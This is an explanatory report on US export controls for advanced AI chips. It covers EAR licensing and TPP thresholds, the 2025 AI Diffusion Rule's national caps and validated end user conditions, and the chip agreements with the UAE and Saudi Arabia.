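# Export controls on AI chips and certification requirements for partner countries

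## How the United States licenses AI chip exports, and what it asks of partner states

The United States restricts who may buy the most advanced AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. The restrictions are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover exports of civilian goods that also have military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS controls exports mainly through licenses, each of which permits a particular export from the United States, reexport from one foreign country to another, or transfer within a foreign country.

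The Bureau of Industry and Security brought AI chips into the export licensing system in October 2022 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which mainly targeted China. A year later, it extended the controls to dozens of other countries (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). It argued that advanced chips help a country develop weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems, and that China wants AI to overtake the armed forces of the United States and its allies.

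Neither rule required friendly governments to sign anything. Since 2025, the United States has made friendly countries' access to AI chips depend on assurances from their governments, reports, checks on who a data center's customers are, and inspections. An example application shows what ordinary licensing already required, and therefore how much of this is new. Suppose a US server maker has sold 1,000 Nvidia H100 data-center chips, released in 2022, to an operator in Qatar.

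### The chip

The exporter first looks for the product in the Commerce Control List, the EAR's catalog of controlled goods. It can classify the product on its own or ask BIS to do so, and BIS has 14 days to answer. AI chips fall under entry 3A090, and servers that contain them fall under 4A090 and a few related entries.

What puts a chip in 3A090 is mostly its total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains the formula:

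TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of times per second, in trillions, that the chip can multiply two numbers and add a third. This step makes up most of the computation in AI models. The industry counts it as two operations, so the formula includes a 2, and "2 × MacTOPS" usually matches the speed on the manufacturer's datasheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers. Chips run faster on shorter numbers, so the formula multiplies by bit length to keep a chip from scoring higher merely because it computes less precisely.

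Nvidia rates the fastest version of the H100 at about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which makes MacTOPS about 989.5. The TPP is then 2 × 989.5 × 8, or roughly 15,800. On 16-bit numbers the chip runs at half the speed and the result is the same. (Nvidia also advertises a doubled speed for data in which half the entries are zeros. The EAR leave that out.)

The main threshold is a TPP of 4,800, and the H100 has more than three times that. A weaker chip can also fall into the top class, 3A090.a, if it has a TPP of at least 1,600 and at least 5.92 TPP per square millimeter of silicon. This second test covers small, dense chips that a buyer could link together. TPP also adds up across chips, so the Qatari order has an aggregate TPP of about 15.8 million. The November 2026 rule on data centers' customers uses a threshold of 12 million, or about 760 H100s.

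### The destination

Whether the sale needs a license then depends on where the chips are going. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts countries into groups. According to its *Country guidance*, group A holds members of the four multilateral export control regimes and countries eligible for the Strategic Trade Authorization license exception. A license exception lets exporters ship without a license if they meet stated conditions. Group B countries are eligible for several such exceptions. Group D holds countries that raise proliferation concerns or are under a US arms embargo, and group E holds state supporters of terrorism and countries under a unilateral embargo.

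A country's subgroup matters more than its letter group. A:5 contains close partners such as Germany and Japan, and A:6 contains a second tier of partners. D:1 covers national security concerns, D:4 covers missile technology, and D:5 covers arms embargoes and includes China and Russia. A country can be in several groups. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* lists Israel under both A and D. In August 2026, the same list had the United Arab Emirates in group A, with a footnote that limits Strategic Trade Authorization to approved entities there.

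The 2022 rule required a license for advanced chips going to China, and BIS soon added Macau. The 2023 rule extended the requirement to every country in country groups D:1, D:4 or D:5 that is not also in A:5 or A:6. This added Qatar and Saudi Arabia through D:4 and Vietnam through D:1. It left out Germany, as well as Malaysia and Singapore, which are in none of those D groups. Chips could go to these three countries without a license unless the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS's February 2025 text required a license for 3A090.a chips to any destination, a change that came with the AI Diffusion Rule and its national caps.

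Companies complained early that the rules were hard to follow. One commenter told BIS that only a small group of specialists could understand the 2022 rule, and that others would break it unknowingly or refuse lawful sales to be safe. BIS disagreed but simplified the calculations in 3A090.

### The application

Assuming no exception covers it, the Qatari sale needs a license. A regular buyer might instead seek to become a validated end user, a company that BIS vets in advance and that may then receive listed goods without a license for each shipment. To apply for a license, the exporter names the parties, including the end user, and describes what the chips are for. The EAR's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748*, as CustomsMobile reproduced it in August 2026, also requires applications for AI chips to include a purchase order or equivalent contract and state the aggregate TPP. BIS will generally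 license no more chips than the purchase order covers, which makes it hard to stockpile licenses for later use.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 750* gives the bureau nine days after registering an application to approve it, announce that it intends to deny it, go back to the applicant, or send the file to other agencies. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy may review any application. Defense and State pay particular attention to goods under "regional stability" controls, which include AI chips, so both would expect to see applications to export them. Each agency then has 30 days to recommend approval, with or without conditions, or denial with legal grounds. An agency that misses the deadline is treated as having no objection. If the agencies disagree, the chair of an interagency committee decides, and a dissenting agency can appeal through two higher bodies and finally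 to the President.

The whole process should take at most 90 days, but the clock can stop while the applicant answers questions, US officials check on the buyer abroad, or the State Department seeks a promise from the buyer's government. Interagency review was slow even before AI chips were an issue. The GAO, Congress's audit office, found that in fiscal year 2000 Commerce sent 83 percent of applications to other agencies, and these took 54 days on average, compared with 28 days for the rest.

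Under the 2023 rule, the agencies reviewed most applications for countries outside D:5 and Macau with a presumption of approval, so they needed a reason to refuse. They applied a presumption of denial to D:5 countries, Macau, and companies from those places operating elsewhere. If the Qatari operator turned out to have a parent in Beijing, the same chips for the same building would go from probable approval to probable refusal. This is why so many later rules depend on who owns the customer.

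If BIS intends to deny an application, it sends the applicant a notice with its reasons and any changes that might make approval possible. The applicant has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS says otherwise, the denial becomes final on the 45th day after the notice, and the applicant then has 45 days to appeal.

An approved license covers only the goods, uses and parties in the application, and it may carry conditions. The exporter has to tell the buyer about any conditions that apply to the buyer. If someone lied or hid a material fact to get the license, the license is void from the day BIS issued it.

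BIS can run a pre-license check to establish who the recipient is and whether the application is accurate. After delivery, US officials can make an end-use check, visiting to confirm that the goods are in the right place and being used properly. Both checks involve visits to another state's territory, so they are the first part of the process in which the Qatari government matters.

### Why the rules follow the chips abroad

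If the Qatari operator later wants to sell half the chips to a firm in Kazakhstan, it still needs permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), even though both companies are foreign and the chips would not pass through the United States. This is because the EAR apply to goods as well as to exporters, and an item that left the United States under the EAR remains subject to them. BIS's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* describes the standard notice on shipping papers that informs foreign recipients of this rule and warns them against diversion, the unauthorized movement of goods to a buyer or country that could not have received them directly.

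US export controls can apply to chips made abroad. The EAR cover some foreign-made products because they contain enough controlled US parts. They cover others under the foreign direct product rules, which apply to certain goods made abroad with US technology or software, or in a plant that depends on US equipment. For example, Nvidia designs the H100 in California, and the manufacturer TSMC makes it in Taiwan. Nearly every advanced chip plant uses American tools and design software, so these rules cover most of the world's leading AI chips. BIS widened the rule for advanced computing in 2023 to cover more destinations, and its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added further rules of this type.

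Under the 2025 text of 3A090, a chip plant that wants to ship certain advanced logic chips, even a plant outside the United States, must presume that they belong in 3A090.a. It can overcome the presumption with either of two attestations. A designer that BIS has approved or that meets set criteria can attest to the chip's performance. Alternatively, the plant or an approved packaging company can attest that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, with somewhat higher limits in later years for chips without high-bandwidth memory. A Taiwanese manufacturer must therefore assess its customers' products for the US government, although Taiwan's government has signed no agreement on this.

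### Promises by foreign parties before AI chips

BIS has long asked foreign buyers to put their intentions in writing. The *Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations) requires the signature of an official who has personal knowledge of the facts, can bind the company, and controls what happens to the goods. The official may not delegate signing to an agent. End users of nuclear goods certify in writing that they will not put the goods to forbidden uses or reexport them without permission where the rules require it. End users of high-performance computers going to certain countries sign a security safeguard plan, which is probably the closest precedent for the promises data centers now make about AI chips.

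Governments used to sign export documents too. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on sales to the Soviet bloc, partly through two documents. Before the sale, the buyer obtained an import certificate from its government and sent it to the exporter, who needed it for the license. After the goods arrived, the buyer's authorities could certify a delivery verification, which also went to the exporter. In principle, each government could then see that a sensitive machine had left one country with export controls and entered another.

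In March 2015, BIS stopped requiring either document from license applicants (Federal Register, 2015). It said that the system had limited use and put needless burdens on exporters. Most commenters agreed. One objected that an import certificate committed the buyer's government to take responsibility for later exports of the goods. BIS answered that this overstated the certificate's purpose, which was only to notify the government that the goods were coming, and that the exporter was responsible for any later export. Ten years later, the United States began asking governments for commitments much closer to the one that commenter had described.

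The eCFR's *Support documents for evaluation of foreign parties in license applications*, in its July 2026 version, and neighboring parts of the EAR show what is left:

| Document | Who signs or issues it | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Import certificate and delivery verification from the buyer's country | The buyer's government | BIS dropped the general requirement in 2015 |
| End-user statement for China | The Chinese government | Still required for certain applications |
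| Firearms import certificate | Governments in the Organization of American States | Still required |
| Hong Kong import and export licenses | The Hong Kong government | Required before shipment; BIS does not use them to judge the application |
| Statement by ultimate consignee and purchaser | The companies that buy and receive the goods | Required for certain major defense equipment; BIS may ask for it in other cases |
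| Nuclear end-use certification | The end user | Still required |
| Security safeguard plan for high-performance computers | The end user | Still required for certain destinations |
| US import certificate and delivery verification | US authorities, for goods entering the United States | Still available when a foreign government asks |

The last row comes from CustomsMobile's August 2026 copy of the EAR's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 748*. The United States still vouches for its own importers under a system that it no longer generally applies to importers in other countries.

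Apart from firearms certificates, the only foreign-government documents that US export rules still require are for China and Hong Kong. An exporter sending Nvidia H100 chips to Qatar does not automatically need an end-user statement, though the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can request one. When a foreign government issues a document, BIS gives no weight to that government's opinion on whether to grant the license.

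### What binds a company and what moves a government

Under the EAR, the United States can punish the exporter, the Qatari operator and anyone else who handles the chips, but not Qatar itself. A foreign state takes on duties toward the United States only if it agrees to them. Even without an agreement, it may have duties in practice, because its conduct changes how BIS treats the companies on its territory, and a government that wants a data-center industry may find that as hard to ignore as a treaty.

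Four instruments recur in the rules since 2025, and they put pressure on different people.

A certification is a formal statement to BIS that specified conditions are met, and the signer is legally responsible for it. For example, one condition in the January 2026 Federal Register rule on sales to China is that shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers for use in the United States. Certification is useful to BIS because a false one is an offense in itself, even if nobody can trace where the chips went. Its weakness is that the signer may know little about who its customers sell to.

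In periodic reports, a company tells BIS what has happened since the sale, such as where the chips are or who has used them. The reports can reveal changes that no one foresaw when signing the original papers, and they give BIS figures to compare with shipping records or another company's reports. But the company under supervision writes them, and if it would lie in a certification, it could also lie in a report.

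A government assurance is a state's commitment to the US government about how chips on its territory will be used and protected. Part 750 already provides for a narrow version. If BIS would otherwise have to reject an application, it can ask for the foreign government's assurance that the end use is suitable. The request goes through the Secretary of State, and the 90-day clock stops as long as the officials involved meet deadlines of five and ten days. Such an assurance covers only the goods in one application. An assurance about all the advanced chips in a country is a much bigger undertaking, since the government needs its own laws and inspectors to fulfill it. The EAR provide no fine for a government that breaks its commitment, but the United States can slow or stop licenses for the country or move it to a less favorable country group. These measures harm local companies, including those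 that did nothing wrong.

Inspection is the only one of the four that does not rely on someone's word, but it requires access. US export officials have no power to search a building in Doha, so they need the operator to let them in and the Qatari authorities to let them work. Under Part 750, if the host government prevents a pre-license check, this counts in the licensing decision. *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, explains that under the October 2022 rules the United States may also tighten restrictions on companies whose governments obstruct end-use checks. A company can therefore lose its supply of chips because a ministry refused a visit, even if the company has met every condition of its license.

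## The 2025 AI Diffusion Rule: national caps and government agreements

On January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, titled *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule required a license to send the most advanced chips to any country. It exempted most buyers in 18 allied and partner countries, kept the near-ban on countries under a US arms embargo, and capped the computing power that every other country could import under license. A government in the capped group could get a higher cap by giving the United States assurances about how it would protect the chips.

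Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply. On May 13, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, so the system was never put into practice.

### Why BIS wanted a worldwide requirement

Earlier chip controls rested on the view that even small numbers of advanced chips could help the Chinese military, while the Diffusion Rule focused on large numbers. Training a leading AI model takes a cluster of many thousands of chips, and BIS wanted those clusters to be in countries where it considered theft, diversion and misuse unlikely. For the same reason, it began to control model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Developers needed a license to export unpublished weights if training the model had taken more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

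BIS justified covering every country by pointing to public reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries without a license requirement. It also wanted to know where chips were, who had them and what they were used for, and it argued that some risk of theft remained even when a vetted company in an allied country owned them. *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas 2025), a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, adds that data centers go where power is cheap, obstacles to building are few and subsidies are generous, and that the countries offering all this are not always reliable US partners or easy to shield from Beijing.

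Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries are a weaker reason for a worldwide license requirement than they appear, because the 2023 rule already required a license to sell to them in any country. A worldwide requirement helps mainly against buyers who hide their owners or secretly resell chips, because BIS can review the sale before the chips are exported. BIS did not estimate how many such buyers there were.

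BIS acknowledged that the controls had drawbacks. It wrote that the world would not get the full benefit of AI unless vetted foreign companies could buy chips in bulk, and that US developers might need large clusters abroad to stay ahead. Much of the rule therefore consists of exceptions to its license requirement.

### Three groups of countries

The 18 favored countries and territories were Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. (The official list has 19 entries because it includes the United States.) BIS required that the government have measures against diversion and that local industry be likely to use advanced AI in ways that served the common security interests of the United States and its allies. BIS did not explain why Ireland met these criteria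 and Austria did not, and the rule contained no procedure for countries to apply to join.

The list did not match any existing country group. Poland, Switzerland and India are all in A:5, the EAR's group of close partners. Under the 2023 rule, companies could ship advanced chips to these countries without a license, but the Diffusion Rule put them under the cap.

Even the favored countries got some new paperwork. A company in one of them could receive chips under a license exception, but only if its ultimate parent also had its headquarters on the list, and only after the owner of the chips had signed a certification. The owner promised that, unless BIS agreed, it would not:

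- put the chips to uses that the EAR forbid
- pass them to anyone located or headquartered outside the listed countries
- rent them to outsiders to train models above the 10²⁶ threshold

A single signed certification also covered later shipments. The exporter had to send it to BIS when the buyer's chips reached a combined TPP of 253 million, equivalent to about 16,000 H100s.

Little changed for the most restricted destinations. The law firm Steptoe counts 25 embargoed destinations, most notably China, in its summary *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. BIS kept its presumption of denial for them and for any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the company operates.

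All remaining countries, well over a hundred, formed the middle group. It included Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, to which chip exports had required licenses since 2023, and Israel, Singapore and most of Latin America, to which they had not.

### The caps

BIS wrote every limit in TPP. One H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, which gives the following equivalents for the middle group.

| Route | Limit in TPP | In H100s | What the limit applies to |
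|---|---|---|---|
| Low-volume exception | 26.9 million | about 1,700 | One buyer, per calendar year |
| National cap | 790 million | about 50,000 | All chips licensed to a country, 2025 to 2027 |
| National cap with a government agreement | Up to 1.58 billion | about 100,000 | The same |
| National validated end user, first quarter of 2025 | 633 million | about 40,000 | One company in one country |
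| National validated end user, last quarter of 2025 | 1.58 billion | about 100,000 | The same |
| National validated end user, last quarter of 2026 | 4.27 billion | about 270,000 | The same |
| National validated end user, 2027 | 5.06 billion | about 320,000 | The same |

The low-volume exception would have made life easier for some buyers. The Qatari operator with its order for 1,000 H100s needed a license under the 2023 rule. Under the Diffusion Rule the order was well below the limit, so the exporter could ship without one. (Another paragraph of the rule leaves this exception off the list of those available in D:1 and D:4 countries such as Qatar. This was probably a drafting mistake, since the exception's own text covers every destination outside D:5 and Macau.)

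BIS tried to stop large buyers from splitting their orders to get around the limit. The limit applied to the ultimate parent company and counted shipments from all sellers. Buyers could not use the exception through a distributor. The buyer had to certify that the new order would not take it over the limit, and the exporter had to send BIS a copy within 30 days of shipping. The exporter also had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s, and the buyer had to report when it had used up its allowance. These checks had a weakness, because only the buyer knew what it had bought from other sellers.

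Exporters needed a license for larger orders. BIS would presume approval until a country had reached 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, and follow a policy of denial after that. The cap was cumulative from 2025 to the end of 2027. Chips exported before 2025 did not count toward it, and a chip stopped counting when its owner lost, broke, moved or resold it.

Every country in the middle group had the same cap, so India, with 1.4 billion people, could license as many chips as Malta, with about half a million. A uniform cap makes some sense if the aim is to keep any one place from assembling a frontier-sized cluster, but it would have constrained large economies and hardly mattered in small ones. Because the cap was measured in TPP, it would also have allowed fewer chips as chips improved. Nvidia's B200, the successor to the H100 generation, has a TPP of about 36,000, so the cap of 790 million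 TPP would have allowed only about 22,000 of them.

Some chips were exempt from the limits. One license exception covered products not designed or marketed for data centers, such as gaming cards. Another let private companies hold chips for manufacturing or storage, and BIS did not count chips under this exception against a country's cap.

### Poland with and without an agreement

Suppose a Polish university that is not a validated end user orders 1,500 H100s in 2025. The order totals about 24 million TPP, so the university can use the low-volume exception and needs no license.

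A Polish cloud company wants 30,000 H100s, or 475 million TPP. Its supplier applies for a license, and BIS reviews the application with a presumption of approval. Once approved, the order leaves 315 million TPP for the rest of Poland until the end of 2027, enough for about 19,900 H100s. A second cloud company then asks for 25,000, about 5,100 more than remain. It can cut its order, or it can apply for the full amount and expect a refusal. Either way, hardly any other Polish company can get a license for the next two years.

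Now suppose Poland has signed an agreement and BIS has doubled its cap to 1.58 billion TPP. Both cloud companies get their chips. Together they use 871 million TPP, which leaves room for another 44,800 H100s.

Foreign companies could also use up Poland's cap. As Perkins Coie, another law firm, interpreted the rule in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a license application from a company from one of the 18 favored countries had a presumption of approval even if the data center was in Poland. But all licensed chips would count against the host country's cap unless the company was a validated end user, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's question-and-answer page, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. A German company without that status could therefore build a data center in Warsaw and leave fewer chips under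 the cap for Polish companies.

Each validated end user had its own ceiling, separate from the national cap, and a country could have several such companies. If the first Polish cloud company gained this status, its purchases would no longer count against Poland's cap, and in 2027 it could own up to 320,000 H100s there. Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) also gives a figure of 320,000 advanced chips for what BIS called national validated end users. BIS set the ceilings to keep these companies about a year, or one generation, behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need.

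An agreement could therefore have been worth much more to Poland than a doubled national cap. Doubling the cap would have given Poland 50,000 more H100s over three years, while a single validated company could have had several times as many. Polish companies probably needed an agreement to gain that status, because BIS's guidelines for validated end users made a government-to-government arrangement a condition for companies from middle-group countries. However, the regulation on applications provided only that the United States "may" seek assurances before approving a company, and BIS never had to settle which text applied.

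### What a government had to promise

Under the rule, a government had to assure the United States that it was committed to protecting advanced chips in line with US national security interests. BIS did not publish a model agreement or a list of the laws a government would need. *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a White House fact sheet released the day the rule was published, was slightly more specific, describing arrangements that would align a country's export controls, clean energy policy and technology security with those of the United States. The rule's provisions on assurances do not mention clean energy.

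The State and Commerce Departments would lead the talks. They could approach a government themselves, but a company could also start the process. An applicant that wanted more chips than the cap allowed was supposed to say so in its license application and give contact details for the relevant officials in the buyer's government. The Polish cloud company with the oversized order could have prompted negotiations between the US and Polish governments in this way.

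If the United States found the assurances adequate, BIS would add the country to a list in the EAR and raise its cap by up to 100 percent. The list was empty when BIS published the rule.

The vague terms let negotiators ask different things of Singapore, a major trading hub, and of a country with no chip industry. But a government could not know beforehand whether it would need new export laws, more inspectors or only a signature, so it could not easily judge whether 50,000 more chips were worth it. An arrangement would also have exposed its companies to a new risk, because either side could end it. BIS could then revoke the status of national validated end users in that country and perhaps stop US and allied cloud companies from operating there under their own validated status.

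### What validated end users had to certify, secure and report

BIS had opened its validated end user program to data centers in October 2024. The Diffusion Rule split the data center program into two categories. Companies from the United States and the 18 favored countries could become universal validated end users, with one authorization covering their data centers everywhere except D:5 countries and Macau. Any company not from a restricted country could apply to become a national validated end user, but it needed a separate authorization for each country. BIS aimed to decide complete universal applications within 30 days and promised to add no conditions beyond its published guidelines, but it made neither commitment to national applicants.

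Universal validated end users had no fixed ceiling in TPP. Instead, BIS limited how they could spread their computing power around the world:

- At most 25 percent could be outside the United States and the 18 favored countries.
- At most 7 percent could be in any single country outside that group.
- A US company also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States.

The total included chips owned by parent companies and subsidiaries. A US company with the equivalent of one million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 at home and could have put up to 250,000 in the middle group, with no more than 70,000 in one country. To use the full 250,000, it would have needed data centers in at least four of those countries. The 70,000 it could install in Poland exceeded Poland's entire basic cap. The rule thus favored large American cloud companies over local ones that lacked validated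 status. A country could still get plenty of computing power if it accepted foreign ownership of the chips.

Both kinds of validated end user had to certify that they would follow the same long set of guidelines, and many of the conditions concerned China. The company could have no ties to the armed forces or military intelligence services that the EAR restrict, including through joint research. It had to observe US limits on investment in Chinese technology even if it was not American. It had to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from restricted-country companies, and it had to tell BIS about joint ventures with them and about their stakes in its own business. (Publicly traded companies could ignore very small shareholdings.)

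The company also needed BIS's permission to train a model above the 10²⁶ threshold outside the United States and the 18 favored countries, or to rent out chips for such training to anyone headquartered outside those countries. It did not need permission to let customers run such a model, or to fine-tune one using no more than a quarter of the original training computation. A data center in Warsaw, for example, could sell access to such a model but would need permission to train one.

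The security conditions were unusually specific. Data centers had to meet the standard the US government applies to cloud services that handle its most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Server rooms could not have windows. Each site needed either guards patrolling around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. Companies had to keep the weights of models above the threshold on machines that served no other organization. If someone could copy those weights out through a connection within six months, the company had to restrict that connection to a narrow interface for running or fine-tuning the model.

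The staff conditions were stricter than most employers would set on their own. The company could not give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, intelligence services or armed forces of a D:5 country or Macau. Former employees of private Chinese companies needed extra vetting. The company also needed a security plan for chips in transit and had 30 days to report any theft, loss or tampering. BIS gave companies until January 15, 2026 to meet the conditions on data-center security, cybersecurity and staff.

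Every February 1 and August 1, a validated end user would have had to account for its chips by facility, including any it had lost or sold and any it had bought but not yet installed. A separate section required an inventory every January 15 and July 15, and national validated end users had to include a list of current customers. Universal validated end users had to give BIS 180 days' notice before chips went to a new data center and 60 days' notice before moving any between countries. BIS could inspect records and sites, and companies had to keep their records for five years.

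National applicants also had to explain how they could prove that their chips had not left the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suggested measuring how long signals took to travel between the chips and secure servers nearby. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that a chip is within a certain distance. This comes closer than anything else in the program to a check that does not depend on the company's honesty. However, BIS asked only for an overview of the applicant's method and did not require any particular one.

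### Objections from governments and industry

The European Commission responded on the day BIS published the rule. In a joint statement, Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said they were concerned about restrictions on selected member states and their companies. They argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and that selling to the whole EU without limits was in America's interest.

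The favored list included 10 of the EU's 27 members. Poland was not on it, and its digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, criticized the decision the same month. The split was awkward for the EU because it operates as a single market. A German company could send servers from Berlin to a data center in Warsaw as ordinary internal trade under EU law, but it would have needed US authorization. BIS did not address this problem in the rule.

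China's Ministry of Commerce also protested on January 13. The rule barely changed the controls on China itself, but it would have made it harder for Chinese companies to get chips, or computing time for training, in other countries.

US companies disagreed about the rule. Steptoe reports that several prominent technology firms publicly criticized it for hampering American business without addressing the security problem, while other AI companies supported it. On January 5, before the rule was released, Oracle executive vice president Ken Glueck argued that it would hand much of the world market to Chinese competitors. On January 13, John Neuffer, head of the Semiconductor Industry Association, complained that the government was rushing out a major change days before a new president took office and without proper input from the industry.

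Neuffer's point about the timing had some merit. BIS did not ask for public comments before it issued the rule, though the Export Control Reform Act did not require it to. It accepted comments afterward, until May 15. Two days after that deadline, the rule's Federal Register page showed 67 comments.

Nvidia's Ned Finkle, also writing on January 13, objected that the rule would control technology already found in ordinary gaming computers. This was overstated, given the exception for chips not meant for data centers. His argument that the rule would reduce American companies' sales was stronger, since BIS had capped sales.

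Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made a narrower case on February 27, 2025, asking the new administration to drop the numerical caps and keep the security standards. He warned that customers in friendly middle-group countries, including Switzerland, Poland, India and Israel, would turn to China if they could not count on American supply. Microsoft would have gained from this change, as it could meet the standards more easily than most companies. But his point about uncertainty does not depend on whether a country ever reached its cap, because a Polish company planning a data center for 2027 could not know how much of the cap others would have used by then.

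Anthropic, the AI developer, supported the rule on April 30 and asked BIS to lower the limit for purchases without a license, because smugglers could exploit orders just below 1,700 H100s. It also wanted to let countries with strong data-center security get more chips through government agreements.

Much of this dispute depends on whether Chinese manufacturers could have supplied comparable chips in large numbers between 2025 and 2027. If they could, the caps would have moved sales from Nvidia to Huawei and done little for security. Otherwise, most customers would have waited, bought less, or rented from an American cloud company. Neither BIS nor its critics offered a forecast detailed enough to settle this question.

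### Non-enforcement and the promised rescission

On May 13, 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. According to the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025), Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told BIS enforcement officials not to enforce it, and the department promised a formal notice in the Federal Register and a replacement rule. In the meantime, the controls from before January 2025 would apply. Sales to most buyers in Poland would therefore need no license, while each sale to Qatar would again need one.

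An instruction to enforcement officials leaves the text of a regulation unchanged, and in late August 2026 CustomsMobile's copy of the EAR still contained the guidelines for validated end users, including the requirement that US companies keep half of their computing power in the United States. Someone who read only the regulations would have thought the Diffusion Rule was in force.

No country ever operated under the caps, so nobody can use buyers' behavior to check claims that the caps would have driven customers to Chinese suppliers or kept large clusters out of risky places.

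## The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia: government commitments in return for chips

On May 13, 2025, the Commerce Department announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule. President Trump was in Riyadh that day, where Saudi Arabia pledged to invest $600 billion in the United States. Two days later, in Abu Dhabi, he announced an agreement on AI with the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The administration had dropped the rule's national caps, but it kept the idea that a government could get more chips for its companies by making commitments to the United States. It negotiated with one country at a time and asked for investment as well as security commitments.

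Companies in both countries had needed licenses for advanced chips since 2023, because BIS listed both under D:4, the country group for missile technology concerns. Both governments wanted large data centers and could pay for them, so the United States could ask for substantial commitments before issuing any licenses.

### What the UAE promised

BIS calls the May 2025 agreement the US-UAE Artificial Intelligence Cooperation framework. According to a White House fact sheet of May 15, the UAE committed to invest in, build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE. It also committed to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones, with strong protections against diversion.

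On the same day, the two presidents unveiled plans for a five-gigawatt data-center campus in Abu Dhabi, with a capacity about equal to the output of five large nuclear reactors. G42, an Emirati AI and cloud computing group, would build it. The group's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of the UAE's president. The two governments said they would jointly regulate access to the computing power, which they reserved for large US cloud companies and other approved providers.

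The UAE's investment commitment is usually called matching investment. If G42 and its American partners finish one gigawatt of data centers in Abu Dhabi, and the governments measure size by power, the UAE must invest in at least one gigawatt of data centers in the United States. The governments could also measure size in chips or dollars, and Bloomberg described the arrangement in October 2025 as dollar-for-dollar. The published wording is unclear about whether a minority stake in an existing American data center counts and how soon the investment must follow. It is also hard to tell how much of the money is new, since the UAE had already pledged in March 2025 to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years.

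The UAE's promise to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure seems to have influenced licensing. *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring on Mondaq, describes BIS's approvals for the UAE government and certain companies as subject to that commitment, which the UAE has reaffirmed.

Neither government published the agreement itself, so outsiders do not know how many chips the UAE may buy, which Emirati laws have to change, whether US officials may enter data centers without notice, or what happens if one side violates the agreement. The best-known figure comes from Reuters, which reported on May 14, 2025 that a preliminary version would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for US companies building there. If these were all B200s, at 36,000 TPP each, they would total 18 billion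 TPP a year, more than 20 times what the Diffusion Rule's basic cap allowed over three years.

G42 had given security assurances before. Members of Congress worried about its ties to Chinese companies, and in January 2024 Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to consider restricting it. G42 said it was cutting those ties and removing Chinese equipment. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under an agreement that included security assurances to the US and UAE governments.

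### What Saudi Arabia promised

Less is public about the Saudi arrangement. On May 12, 2025, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. The next day, Nvidia announced it would sell Humain 18,000 GB300 chips for a first data center and several hundred thousand chips over five years. These were commercial plans, and the deliveries still needed US licenses.

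The US and Saudi governments signed their own agreement, the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership, when the crown prince visited Washington on November 18, 2025. He also raised the investment pledge to almost $1 trillion. According to the White House, Saudi Arabia would get access to leading American AI systems while US technology stayed protected from foreign influence. It did not explain what the Saudi government had to do to protect the technology. The investment pledge covers the whole economy and, as published, has no formula like the UAE's promise to match its data centers.

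### The approvals that followed

| Date | Buyer | Quantity | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 13, 2025 | Humain | 18,000 Nvidia GB300s | Nvidia announced the sale; it still needed a license |
| September 2025 | Microsoft, for the UAE | Equivalent of 60,400 Nvidia A100s | The Commerce Department issued licenses |
| November 19, 2025 | G42 | Up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s | The Commerce Department authorized the exports |
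| November 19, 2025 | Humain | Up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s | The Commerce Department authorized the exports |
| July 10, 2026 | UAE government agencies, G42, Core42 and eight US companies | No stated limit | No license needed |

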